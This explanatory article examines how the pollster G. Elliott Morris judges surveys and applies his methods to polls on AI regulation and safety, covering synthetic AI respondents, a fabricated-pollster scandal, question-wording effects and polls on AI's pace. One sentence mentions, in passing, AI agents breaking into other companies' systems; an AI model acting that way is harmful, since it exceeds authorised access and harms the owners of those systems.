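# How G. Elliott Morris reads polls on AI regulation and safety

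## Who Morris is and what he has published on AI and public opinion

G. Elliott Morris is an American data journalist and pollster. He writes *Strength In Numbers*, a newsletter on politics and public opinion, and since May 2025 he has run a monthly national poll with the survey firm Verasight. Most of his work is about elections, presidential approval and how polling works, and very little of it is about artificial intelligence.

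Survey firms, news services and advocacy groups now ask Americans whether the government should regulate AI, whether the technology is dangerous, and whether they would accept a data center (a large building full of the computers that AI runs on) in their town. The people who publish the results often want someone to act on them, so it matters whether a given poll is any good. Morris has published a good deal of advice on how to judge polls, but he developed nearly all of it from election polls and polls about other issues. Readers mostly have to apply it to AI polls themselves.

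### Career

Morris studied government, history and computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. From 2018 to 2023 he was a data journalist at *The Economist* and, according to the biography on his website, the lead developer of its election forecasting models. His book *Strength in Numbers: How Polls Work and Why We Need Them* came out in July 2022. In 2023 he moved to ABC News as editorial director of data analytics, in charge of FiveThirtyEight (538), a website that averaged polls and forecast elections. He ran it until Disney, ABC's owner, closed it in March 2025, as the trade publication MediaPost reported in *G. Elliott Morris Debuts Strength In Numbers On Substack*.

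Morris launched the newsletter within two months. In *One year of Strength In Numbers!*, Morris (2026) writes that it began on May 11, 2025, with a mailing list of about 6,000 people, many of them from an earlier version that had gone dormant. By September 2026 he reported more than 72,000 readers. He also set up FiftyPlusOne with two former 538 colleagues, Mary Radcliffe and Katie Marriner. The site collects and averages other pollsters' surveys and publishes election forecasts. In August 2026 he started his own company, Wave Polling and Research.

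### What he thinks polls are for

The book began as an attempt to explain why the polling errors of 2016 and 2020 were less unusual than the press made them seem. Morris told Grossmann (2022) how the book changed, on *The past and future of polling*, a podcast of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Reading the polling profession's old journals, he kept finding pollsters and academics who cared about something other than predicting elections. They wanted to know what the public would like the government to do and, more basically, which problems it would like the government to notice. His example was a question about whether people have trouble paying rent or buying groceries. The core of his case for polling is that leaders who have this information can represent people better.

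Morris thinks leaders should consider polls but never rely on them alone. He agreed with critics that polls can lead politicians to make bad decisions about wars and rights, and he rejected what the political scientist Sidney Verba called "government by survey". This was partly because advocacy organizations can release polls to promote positions they already hold, and Morris thought tying policy to such polls would be a bad idea. Legislators also weigh their own convictions, pressure from interest groups and activists, and public opinion as it reaches them through the media.

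He also doesn't think polls are very precise. He told Grossmann to expect an individual election poll to miss a candidate's share by five or six points on average. A miss of two or three points can change the predicted winner of a close election, but he argued that it hardly matters when 60% or 65% of people favor a policy.

Grossmann doubted that the problems with issue polls are so minor. Studies of ballot measures show that large majorities in early polls tend to shrink once a campaign starts, and on many issues people answer without having much of an opinion, so the wording of the question strongly affects their answers. Morris replied that a referendum is an imperfect test, since its voters differ from the people polled and tend to favor the status quo. But he partly conceded the main point, agreeing that "non-attitudes" (answers from people with no settled view) are a real problem and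 that the further a result is from an even split, the more careful one should be about what it measures.

The exchange is the part of the interview most relevant to AI, though he was not talking about AI. Polls on AI rules often show large majorities, even though many respondents have not thought the subject through. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), conducted by RMG Research, 36% said they were not sure whether AI poses a serious threat to national security.

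### How the monthly poll works

The Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll repeats the same core questions each month, such as presidential approval and which party people would back for the House of Representatives, and adds others about the news. Paying subscribers can also submit questions. In *Big survey results drop tomorrow*, Morris (2026) says the philosophy is to ask about matters of more consequence to the average voter than those in the usual media survey, and to use new question formats.

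One of those formats is the survey experiment. Morris described an early one to Benson in *Leading the polls*, a 2026 interview. Half the respondents answered a question about mass deportations and then one about Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a man the government had sent to El Salvador. The other half answered them in reverse order. People who heard about Abrego Garcia first were considerably more likely to take the Democratic position on deportations. Morris designed the experiment to produce and measure this question-wording effect, a change in answers caused by how a pollster phrases, orders or introduces a question.

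Verasight's description of a different survey, run in March 2026 for several clients, gives a fair idea of how the firm builds a sample. Verasight (2026) collected answers from 5,000 US adults who had passed its quality checks and split them at random into five groups of 1,000, each of which got about a fifth of the questions. It then weighted each group, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembled the country. If college graduates were 45% of a sample but 35% of adults, for instance, each graduate would count as roughly 0.78 of a person. Verasight weighted on age, race, sex, income, education, region, party allegiance, 2024 vote and whether people live in a metropolitan area.

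Those last two address a difficulty that Morris raised in 2022. Republicans had become less willing than Democrats to answer surveys, and there is no official count of Republicans in the electorate to weight to. Verasight instead weights to a three-year average from the Pew Research Center's reference surveys. Because of choices like this one, Morris (2026) declares in *All polls are models now* that the old method of dialing 1,000 people at random and adjusting the sample slightly is dead. (The title refers to statistical models, not AI models.) He attributes most of one pollster's error of more than twenty points to how the pollster counted voters, and less of it to whom the pollster chose to interview.

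Morris publishes the results as toplines and crosstabs. Toplines are the results for all respondents together. Anyone can download them for every question from his archive, *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Poll Releases*, along with the margin of error and basic notes on method. Crosstabs break the same results down by group, such as party or age. He makes crosstabs free when he mentions them in an article, but reserves the full set for paying subscribers and reporters who ask.

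The margin of error is how far chance in sampling would usually move a poll's result from the true figure. For a simple random sample, the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that covers 95 samples out of 100. If 1,000 people split evenly, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. For a crosstab of 300 people who split evenly, the same calculation gives 5.7 points.

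That calculation does not account for weighting, which usually adds uncertainty because a few people's answers can count for a lot. Only some pollsters include this added uncertainty in their margins of error. The Napolitan survey, which had 1,000 respondents and light weighting, reports a margin of exactly 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls regularly on AI, reports 4.2 points for a sample of 1,007 likely voters in *AI Toplines* (2026). If weighting accounts for the whole difference, those 1,007 people provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 544. So a poll with a smaller reported margin is not necessarily better, because the pollster may have left out the effect of weighting.

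Morris told Grossmann that he doubles a poll's published margin of error, because sampling is only one source of error. Grossmann described another source, having seen large biases in his own online surveys on questions such as how many people work from home. Certain kinds of people are available to take online surveys, he said, and nobody corrects for it. Polls on AI could have a similar bias. People who answer surveys on a screen may well be more comfortable with new technology than people who don't, and weighting by age and education would fix only part of that.

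### What he has published on AI

The earliest item is Morris (2023), *Artificial intelligence and "big data" cannot replace public opinion polls*, a paywalled newsletter issue dated April 10, 2023. It also covers ticket splitting and a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

Morris returned to the subject on September 2, 2025, in another paid post, *AI can't replace polling* (Morris, 2025). It opens with a 1955 Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews one representative American and works out everybody else's vote. Morris criticizes startups, including the New York company Aaru, that use language models in place of human respondents and call the product an AI poll. He and Verasight had tested such synthetic respondents against real ones and found them error-prone, according to a free summary, FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

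Both posts treat AI as a rival to polling. Public opinion about AI itself comes up in the Sunday roundup of September 20, 2026, *How to update your beliefs with new polling data* (Morris, 2026). According to its subtitle, just 11% of Americans want an AI data center built in their town. The roundup was free on publication, but most of his posts go behind the paywall after six months.

Morris also mentions on the newsletter's "about" page that he uses AI to sort the answers people write in their own words. In an essay of September 6, 2026, *Notes on building an independent media and polling ecosystem in 2026*, Morris (2026) complains that the social network X distorts smart analysts' sense of what other people believe by making far-right opinions look common. He says he sees this anecdotally, especially among economists and people close to Silicon Valley, and above all among those who work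 in AI, but he offers no data. If he is right, some people in the AI industry have a poor sense of the public whose views on AI they are trying to guess.

His interviews add little about AI. The conversation with Benson covers prediction markets as a possible replacement for polls and doesn't mention AI. The podcast with Bostic (2025), *Strength in Numbers with G. Elliott Morris*, covers the role of polling in a democracy and his July 2025 poll, whose advertised topics included the president's approval, the year's big budget bill and third parties. *No roundup post today; I'm wrangling our poll data* lists the subjects of the September 2025 monthly poll as the usual tracking questions, tariffs, the economy and a looming government shutdown, but not AI. Readers can check other months in the free topline reports, which cover every question.

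Morris has no known post devoted to AI regulation or AI safety. The closest he comes is the data-center figure, which concerns where people want data centers built rather than what rules they want for AI. None of the top twelve posts on his list of most popular articles in March 2026 was about AI.

Morris's polling partner, Verasight, has studied the subject in depth. In April 2026 it released *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters whose registration it had checked against commercial voter files. Verasight ran the survey separately from its monthly poll with Morris, so the findings are not his, though they are easy to attribute to him.

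### What he sells

In the September 2026 essay, Morris discloses his business interests, which include the newsletter, a one-third share of FiftyPlusOne (which sells data to commercial clients), and Wave, through which he does survey research for several political and non-political clients. Wave specializes in multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a statistical method that turns a national poll into estimates for states and districts. MRP models how opinion varies with people's characteristics and where they live, then adds up the predictions according to who lives in each place. Morris stresses that the monthly poll with Verasight is not a Wave product, although the newsletter licenses Wave's method to analyze the data. He also gives paid speeches, including to Fortune 500 companies.

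In *Political journalism needs fewer "takes" and more analytical legwork*, Morris says he tries to keep "a hard line" between his consulting and the newsletter. Readers have to take that largely on trust. He names none of Wave's clients in the September essay, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them has a stake in AI policy.

Subscription revenue also gives Morris more reason to write about elections than about AI. In *Polls and "fundamentals" basically agree about the blue wave*, Morris (2026) tells readers that the months before an election always bring in the most new revenue. He argues that money from readers lets him ask questions "closer" to the average American than a television network would. That may be true, but the people who pay for a polling newsletter and send in survey questions, whom he calls "poll sickos", are hardly average Americans.

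Morris's financial interest is most direct in the posts about synthetic respondents. He and Verasight both make money from interviewing real people, and the startups he criticizes sell a cheaper substitute. This doesn't justify dismissing the test, which compared the models' answers with those of actual respondents, but the result would be more convincing if someone without a financial stake reproduced it. He has no comparable publicly known stake in AI regulation.

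## Deciding whether a poll should count

In March 2026, in what looked like an ordinary poll story, the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. Aaru, the company that produced the number, had put the questions to computer programs that simulate people and hadn't interviewed anyone. Morris uses the case in FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) to explain why his site leaves such numbers out of its averages and forecasts. Its policy is that a source must interview human beings for its work to count as a poll.

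Morris had already said in the subtitle of his September 2025 post, *AI can't replace polling*, that using synthetic respondents "betrays the public" and that their answers to key questions are inaccurate. He sees it as a betrayal because, as he explains on FiftyPlusOne, a poll is a way for voters to be heard, and a language model can only predict what they would probably say. He grants that the predictions could become very accurate, perhaps soon, but he still wouldn't call them polls.

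He also has a statistical worry about averaging synthetic results. Averaging polls works because pollsters make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Synthetic results often come from similar models and source material, sometimes including earlier polls, so their mistakes are likely to skew in the same direction. Generating 50,000 fake respondents instead of 500 adds no information about the public.

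Polls and predictions are not sharply distinct. Morris says that all polls are models now, and his company sells MRP estimates for districts where hardly anyone took the survey. But MRP starts from people who answered the question, while a synthetic sample can produce an answer to a question that no person has been asked.

### Tests of synthetic respondents

For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used a Verasight survey of 1,500 adults conducted that June. Morris gave a language model a short description of each person (age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party) and told it to choose the answer that person would give. He compared its choices with the real answers. Across six OpenAI models, the average error per answer option ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points.

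The best model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated President Trump's approval at 39%, which isn't bad given that the real figure was 42%. The crosstabs were worse, with an average error of 8 points. The model estimated disapproval among Black respondents at 85%, when it was actually 70%. It did worst on a question about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, a proposal too recent for its training data. Real people opposed it by 43% to 28%, and 29% didn't know. The model estimated that people supported it by 59% to 41%, with nobody unsure.

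GPT-4o-mini is a small model and the descriptions were thin, so Verasight kept trying. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built the strongest version they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's politics, and had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions. They also told the model roughly how often people say "don't know" to different kinds of question.

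The average error was 6.6 points. It was about 2 points on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would show by chance, but 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a recent military strike in Venezuela. The average error was larger when the results were broken down by party, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model pulled both groups toward an even split. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the overall error by only a tenth of a point.

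None of the 16 questions concerned AI. But the method did well where party loyalty largely determines the answer and badly where people hadn't thought much about the subject, and AI rules look more like the second case. Morris and colleagues also report an earlier test of 52 questions on subjects including technology, health care and education, with an average error of 14.5 points.

Verasight sells interviews with real people, so it matters that others have reached similar conclusions. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found error rates too high for practical use by marketers or public officials, although they thought some openly available models could become highly accurate under certain conditions. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* describes the center's own experiments, which found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views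 less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

The best case for language models in opinion research comes from work that uses them to classify real people instead of inventing respondents. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch start with real social media users and have a model infer their demographic traits and political preferences from their posts. The model's errors are therefore limited to mislabeling real people.

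This reply deals with much of the accuracy problem. It doesn't answer his objection about being heard, because nobody asks these users anything. FiftyPlusOne wouldn't count the result as a poll. The method also seems better suited to elections than to AI policy, since many people post about the candidate they support but probably very few post about whether the government should test AI models before release.

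Some firms mix human and AI respondents. According to Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people, so nearly a quarter of its respondents were AI. FiftyPlusOne excludes these mixed polls too.

### Real surveys with fake answers

A pollster who sets out to interview people can still end up with answers from software, or from people who click at random for the reward. Pew Research Center says it interviews only real people, whom it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Most cheap online polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign up to take surveys for money. In Pew's example, someone running five automated accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 from using AI to cheat on Pew's own panel.

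Pew sees some value in opt-in polls, which can match better samples on the views of adults overall but do worse on young adults and rare behaviors. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve" regardless of the question, so a poll that asks people whether they agree that AI is risky may overstate agreement. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluated trap questions, a commercial fraud filter and matching respondents to voter records, and found that screening only partly solves the problem.

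### The Wedgewood case

Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and published polls of closely watched midterm races over the next four months. It had made up nearly all of them. Greene (2026) reported in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that *The New York Times* cited about 15. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin also used Wedgewood's polls.

These outlets had asked questions first. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, write that Wedgewood gave them two names, one of a person with confirmed polling experience, and that its description of its methods held up. Pollsters often leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation, so nothing seemed odd. The *Times* got answers about staff, sampling, weighting and funding. According to Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*,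 RealClearPolitics excluded Wedgewood on cruder grounds, because the firm had no track record or staff page and its website looked like a placeholder. Those criteria worked here, but they would also exclude honest newcomers.

In October a trusted source gave FiftyPlusOne evidence that Wedgewood's data might be fake. The site asked for the raw answers to Wedgewood's latest poll, on the Mississippi Senate race, which had come out hours after a well-known forecaster rated that race more competitive. Wedgewood sent a file on October 15, according to a corrected version of the article by Radcliffe and colleagues. The file was too clean, with a design effect of only 1.18. The design effect measures how much weighting adds to a poll's uncertainty, and 1 means it adds none. A low figure is normally a good sign, but it is hard to get from a cheap online sample.

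FiftyPlusOne then paid $900 for 600 interviews from Pollfish, the survey platform Wedgewood said it had used, and asked the same questions. It wanted to see what a real Pollfish file looks like, not who was ahead. In the real file, as Clement recounts, Black and white respondents each made up 48% of the unweighted sample, while Wedgewood's was 67% white. Pollfish also gives each interview a number that rises with the time of completion, but the numbers in Wedgewood's file bore no relation to the time.

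When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment on October 20, Wedgewood posted a statement admitting that it had fabricated its data as an "experimental project" to see how easily a fake pollster could gain attention. It still claimed that one poll, conducted in Nebraska and paid for by donors, was genuine. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports harm to at least one real campaign. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan candidate, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll showed her in single digits.

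Morris and his co-authors reject Wedgewood's claim that they hadn't vetted it, and they did expose the fraud. But their first round of vetting consisted largely of asking questions, which a determined liar can answer. They now plan to meet new pollsters in person or by video and may inspect raw data, partly because AI tools make convincing paperwork easy to produce. A fake poll on AI policy might go undetected for longer. Suspicion of Wedgewood grew out of a closely followed race, and an election would eventually have tested its numbers, whereas most questions about AI rules never go to a vote.

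### Who paid for the poll

FiftyPlusOne doesn't ban sponsored polls, most of which involve real interviews. Its standards require pollsters to name political clients, and the site marks those polls as partisan. If a firm hides its sponsors but answers questions about its methods, FiftyPlusOne may keep its polls and treat all of them as partisan. Pollsters must show that their work is real, but they don't have to be accurate, since the site's models can adjust for inaccuracy.

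The Public Sentiment Institute failed that test in August 2026. Campaign records showed that James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, had paid the institute for polling one day before it released a poll of his race that listed no sponsor. The institute then admitted that it had counted some supporters of a rival, Jay Collins, as Fishback supporters because it didn't believe Collins could be polling in the twenties. Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%, according to Strength In Numbers (2026). FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the institute for altering the answers, though the hidden payment alone would not necessarily have led to a ban.

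Morris is generally wary of advocacy groups' polls, but he is not known to have assessed either AIPI or Blue Rose Research. Both published AI polls in 2026 that the national press covered.

#### AIPI on reviewing models before release

AIPI wants stronger AI safety rules, and it put its own name on the poll. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. In the question that made news, respondents first read that some officials warned too much regulation "could create red tape and slow American innovation", while others thought the most advanced models might need a safety review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed". They then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would "rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models" and step in "mainly after problems occur". Under "safety review", it would "create a formal review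 process" that the most advanced models must go through before wide release.

Respondents preferred safety review by 68% to 20%, with 12% not sure. Among Democrats, 76% chose it, as did 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprinted USA TODAY story, said that 68% "would support" a formal review. But those respondents only preferred it to one alternative, which wasn't very appealing because the government would mostly wait for something to go wrong. The comparison to drugs also made review more appealing, because people already accept that medicines need approval. If the questions ran in their published order, respondents had also already read twice about AI-assisted bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

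However, the introduction does give the case against regulation, and people are less likely to say yes automatically when choosing between two policies than when asked whether they agree with a statement, as in another item in the same poll. The statement was that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and unsurprisingly, 84% agreed.

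AIPI also asked about review in other ways, which makes it possible to check how much the wording matters:

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Support formal safety review | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Prefer required to voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Prefer safety review to light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |

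A majority is in favor in every version, but the party gap reverses. Republicans are nine points more favorable than Democrats on the first question and twelve points less favorable on the last. The first describes testing that the federal government was already doing, and the second describes a plan that White House officials were considering, so some people may have been reacting to the Trump administration. With roughly 350 people in each party, single gaps of this size could be partly chance. But the same people answered all four questions, and a 21-point swing is harder to attribute to chance.

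The choice of alternative can matter far more than this. When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) offered a temporary ban on building more powerful AI against no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When it offered nearly the same ban against mandatory safety measures, 21% did. An advocate for a ban could accurately quote the first number, and an opponent the second. AIPI published both results and pointed out the contrast in *The AI Safety Majority*.

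#### Blue Rose on workers and tech companies

Blue Rose Research tests political messages, including for how much they increase support for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) names no outside sponsor. On March 11, 2026, the firm asked 6,594 people in online panels which of two priorities should matter more to the government in managing AI's growth. One was "providing help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" through new jobs and basic benefits, "even if that means limiting the amount" tech companies can profit. The other was "incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating" and outcompete the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs" in the US.

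Respondents chose helping workers over helping tech companies, 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure. Even Trump voters chose it, 50% to 24%. The question looks balanced because each option has a downside, but helping workers means tech companies lose some profit, while helping tech companies means Americans lose their jobs. Neither option raises anyone's taxes. Someone who thinks AI will create more jobs than it destroys has no good answer. Press coverage can tilt the question further. Gizmodo quoted the worker option without its downside but kept the "even if" in the other one.

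*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the question assumes workers and companies can gain only at each other's expense. That criticism is fair, but ITIF goes too far in concluding that the result is no evidence of what people want, since one in five respondents chose the tech companies even on these unfavorable terms. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite", but that phrase comes from the firm's own commentary and from a question in a separate survey three months earlier.

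Sponsors can influence a result by choosing the wording, the headline and which findings to release, but that doesn't make a finding false. University of Maryland researchers found 79% in favor of a government test before AI programs go into use, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review before release. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but AIPI's 68% is the lowest of the three. Blue Rose reported that 44% of people were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, which doesn't fit well with a story about public alarm. But its slides draw on at least four surveys and don't give the full questionnaire for any of them, so readers can't tell what people had read just before they chose between workers and tech companies.

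## Reading what a poll says about AI rules and risks

Wording affects independent polls too, and Morris measured how much it mattered in one of his own with his Abrego Garcia experiment. In spring 2025 Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland traveled to El Salvador to see Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported by mistake. Morris says the reaction in the House was that Democrats shouldn't draw attention to the case. He told Benson that he wanted to "root this conversation in data", so he put the experiment in the first Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll.

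The poll questioned 1,000 adults from May 1 to 6, 2025. Half answered the deportation question first, and they favored deporting all immigrants who had entered the country illegally, by 49% to 33%. The other half first read about Abrego Garcia's mistaken deportation, and they opposed deporting all such immigrants, by 43% to 39%. Morris (2025), in *Americans oppose cuts to Medicaid, want Democrats to control the U.S. House*, reports this as a 20-point fall in net support, meaning support minus opposition. Support itself fell by 10 points. Both numbers are correct, but the net figure makes the change sound twice as large. With about 500 people in each half, chance could easily produce a 6-point difference in support, so 10 points is probably a real effect. The result for the whole sample, 44% to 38%, averages the two halves.

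In the same poll, 49% opposed deporting immigrants protected by a judge's order, and 29% were in favor. So the broad policy was more popular than one of its details. Morris had made a similar argument two weeks before the poll in *Trump's immigration agenda is not popular* (2025), which sets out the facts of the Abrego Garcia case before asking readers a question about immigration policy. The same sequence lowered support in his experiment. Neither sequence is the right one, and the experiment can't measure how long the effect lasts after the survey.

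Morris is not known to have published any results from the monthly poll about AI regulation, AI safety or AI's effect on jobs. Applying his approach to other pollsters' surveys on those subjects mostly means checking what people had read before answering and which answers they could choose.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI is moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. That range is wide for questions that sound alike, but each pollster asked something different.

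| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% |
| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% |
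| Fox News, Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" going too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop AI development, slow it, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS got results at opposite ends of the range, although both asked what companies should do and they finished interviewing nine days apart. Only 14% chose the current pace in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 37% in the CBS poll. Chance can't explain the difference. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Quinnipiac's 3.5 points and CBS's 2.5 give 4.3 points, far less than the gap between the results. The questions were also worded differently. Quinnipiac attached the phrase about evaluating safety to "stop" and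 "slow down" but not to the current pace. This gives people a reason to stop and a point at which work could resume, and it makes carrying on sound like skipping the safety check.

Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways, which could account for some of the spread. But YouGov conducted both the CBS poll and the Economist poll, and the results were 16 points apart. One sampled adults and the other registered voters, which might explain a few points. More of the gap probably comes from the questions, because one poll asked for a judgment about AI's pace and the other asked what companies should do. People can think AI is advancing too quickly and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because they expect Chinese companies to keep going.

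The Economist question is also a little lopsided, because it mentions "too quickly" and "too slowly", but "about the right pace" appears only in the list of answers. Just 21% picked that answer, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll and 33% in the Fox poll, where the question itself included it.

Timing matters less than one might expect. The Economist/YouGov figure was already above 70% in May, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). That was before AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer and before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. Fox's lower number could reflect the calmer mood of January or its question, which asked about the *use* of AI. Fox would have to repeat the question to show which.

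Other polls fall outside Hendrix's range or only seem to belong in it. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September survey in which half of voters said AI is moving too fast. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but someone pleased with the pace could say the same.

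Still, all five polls in the table found that a majority favored caution, and no more than 8% in any of them wanted AI to go faster. Support for stopping altogether was much lower, at 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) correctly said that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### Whether the government should do more

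In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center reported that 65% of Americans in spring 2026 thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The figure was 68% in the summer, which the center treats as no change. It was 76% in an October University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, which Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) describe in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

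Whether people answer "too little" depends on what they think the government does now, and the answer doesn't show what more they want it to do. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about bioweapons would both choose it. Annenberg's summer survey, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, suggests that everyday harms are a large part of the concern. Of 13 areas of life, people were most negative about AI's effect on privacy and data security, followed by children's safety online and jobs.

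Some pollsters ask how much regulation people want. In a January Ipsos poll, 50% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, 41% a minor role and 9% none, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. When Verasight asked registered voters a similar question in April, 57% wanted significant regulation, 34% some regulation and 9% minimal regulation. Either poll could support a headline that 91% of Americans want AI regulated, or that only about half want much regulation. The second is more useful, since few people in the debate over AI policy want no rules at all.

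Verasight also asked the same voters about other industries. More of them wanted significant regulation for AI than for social media, casinos, sports betting or stock trading, and the share was larger only for pharmaceutical companies. This comparison is better evidence than the 57% alone, because people who would say yes to regulating anything raise the figure for every industry.

People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it well. FiftyPlusOne also cites Fox's January poll, in which 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll in which two-thirds said government policy probably or certainly won't make sure people use AI appropriately. In the same month, Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent,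 rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The urgency result on its own would make the public sound more hopeful about Washington than it is.

Such results are easy to misread. In April, 43% told Verasight that the companies developing AI should be primarily responsible for its safety, while 28% said the government and 26% said an independent body. "Responsible" can mean in charge, but it can also mean obliged to do the work and take the blame, so this result isn't necessarily support for self-regulation. Verasight's June survey, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), makes that reading unlikely. Asked who should have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. Only 9% thought AI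 companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

### Named rules and fear of catastrophe

Specific rules get even more support than regulation in general. In that June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% agreed that companies should have to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 81% thought the government should have the authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Morris found the reverse on deportation, where the details were less popular than the broad policy.

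One reason may be that the AI questions don't mention any drawbacks. Real disputes would be about who decides that a system is risky and how much risk is too much, and the wording of the question about blocking a release leaves most of that out. When respondents were asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. Support for safety review from a large majority therefore doesn't mean that most people would support any particular reviewer.

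Verasight also tested a much more radical idea, a law that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69%, but it was 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed the idea. Among Republicans, naming him lowered support from 59% to 48%. Verasight assigned the two versions at random, as Morris did with his question order. The overall 5-point difference is about as large as chance could produce after accounting for weighting, but the 11-point difference among Republicans is probably real, assuming about a third of the sample was Republican.

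Verasight presents the 48% as a sign of bipartisan potential, but it could just as well be a warning. If more than two-thirds of people approve of taking half the stock of an industry, some of them are probably expressing annoyance with tech companies, and some of the 89% who support safety rules may be doing the same. Sponsors' names affect answers on other subjects too. In a YouGov experiment that FiftyPlusOne describes, 57% approved of a new government website for drug discounts, but only 41% did when the question included the name TrumpRx.

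ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That comes closer to measuring how many people fear that AI will kill everyone than the 89% and 77% in Quinnipiac's poll, which don't measure that fear. The 33% is a remarkable number of people, but 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Most people who want AI to slow down may have those problems in mind. "High risk" also has no fixed meaning, and for a catastrophe as large as extinction, one person might call a 5% chance high while another might reserve the word for 50%.

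Polls on jobs show how much the answer options can affect results, even when most people agree. In Verasight's April survey, 78% agreed that AI will increase unemployment and 23% disagreed. In May the firm asked whether AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years and let people say they were neutral. According to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), 68% agreed, 21% were neutral and 11% disagreed. The May statement was also stronger, so the neutral option may not explain the whole drop in agreement.

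### Party

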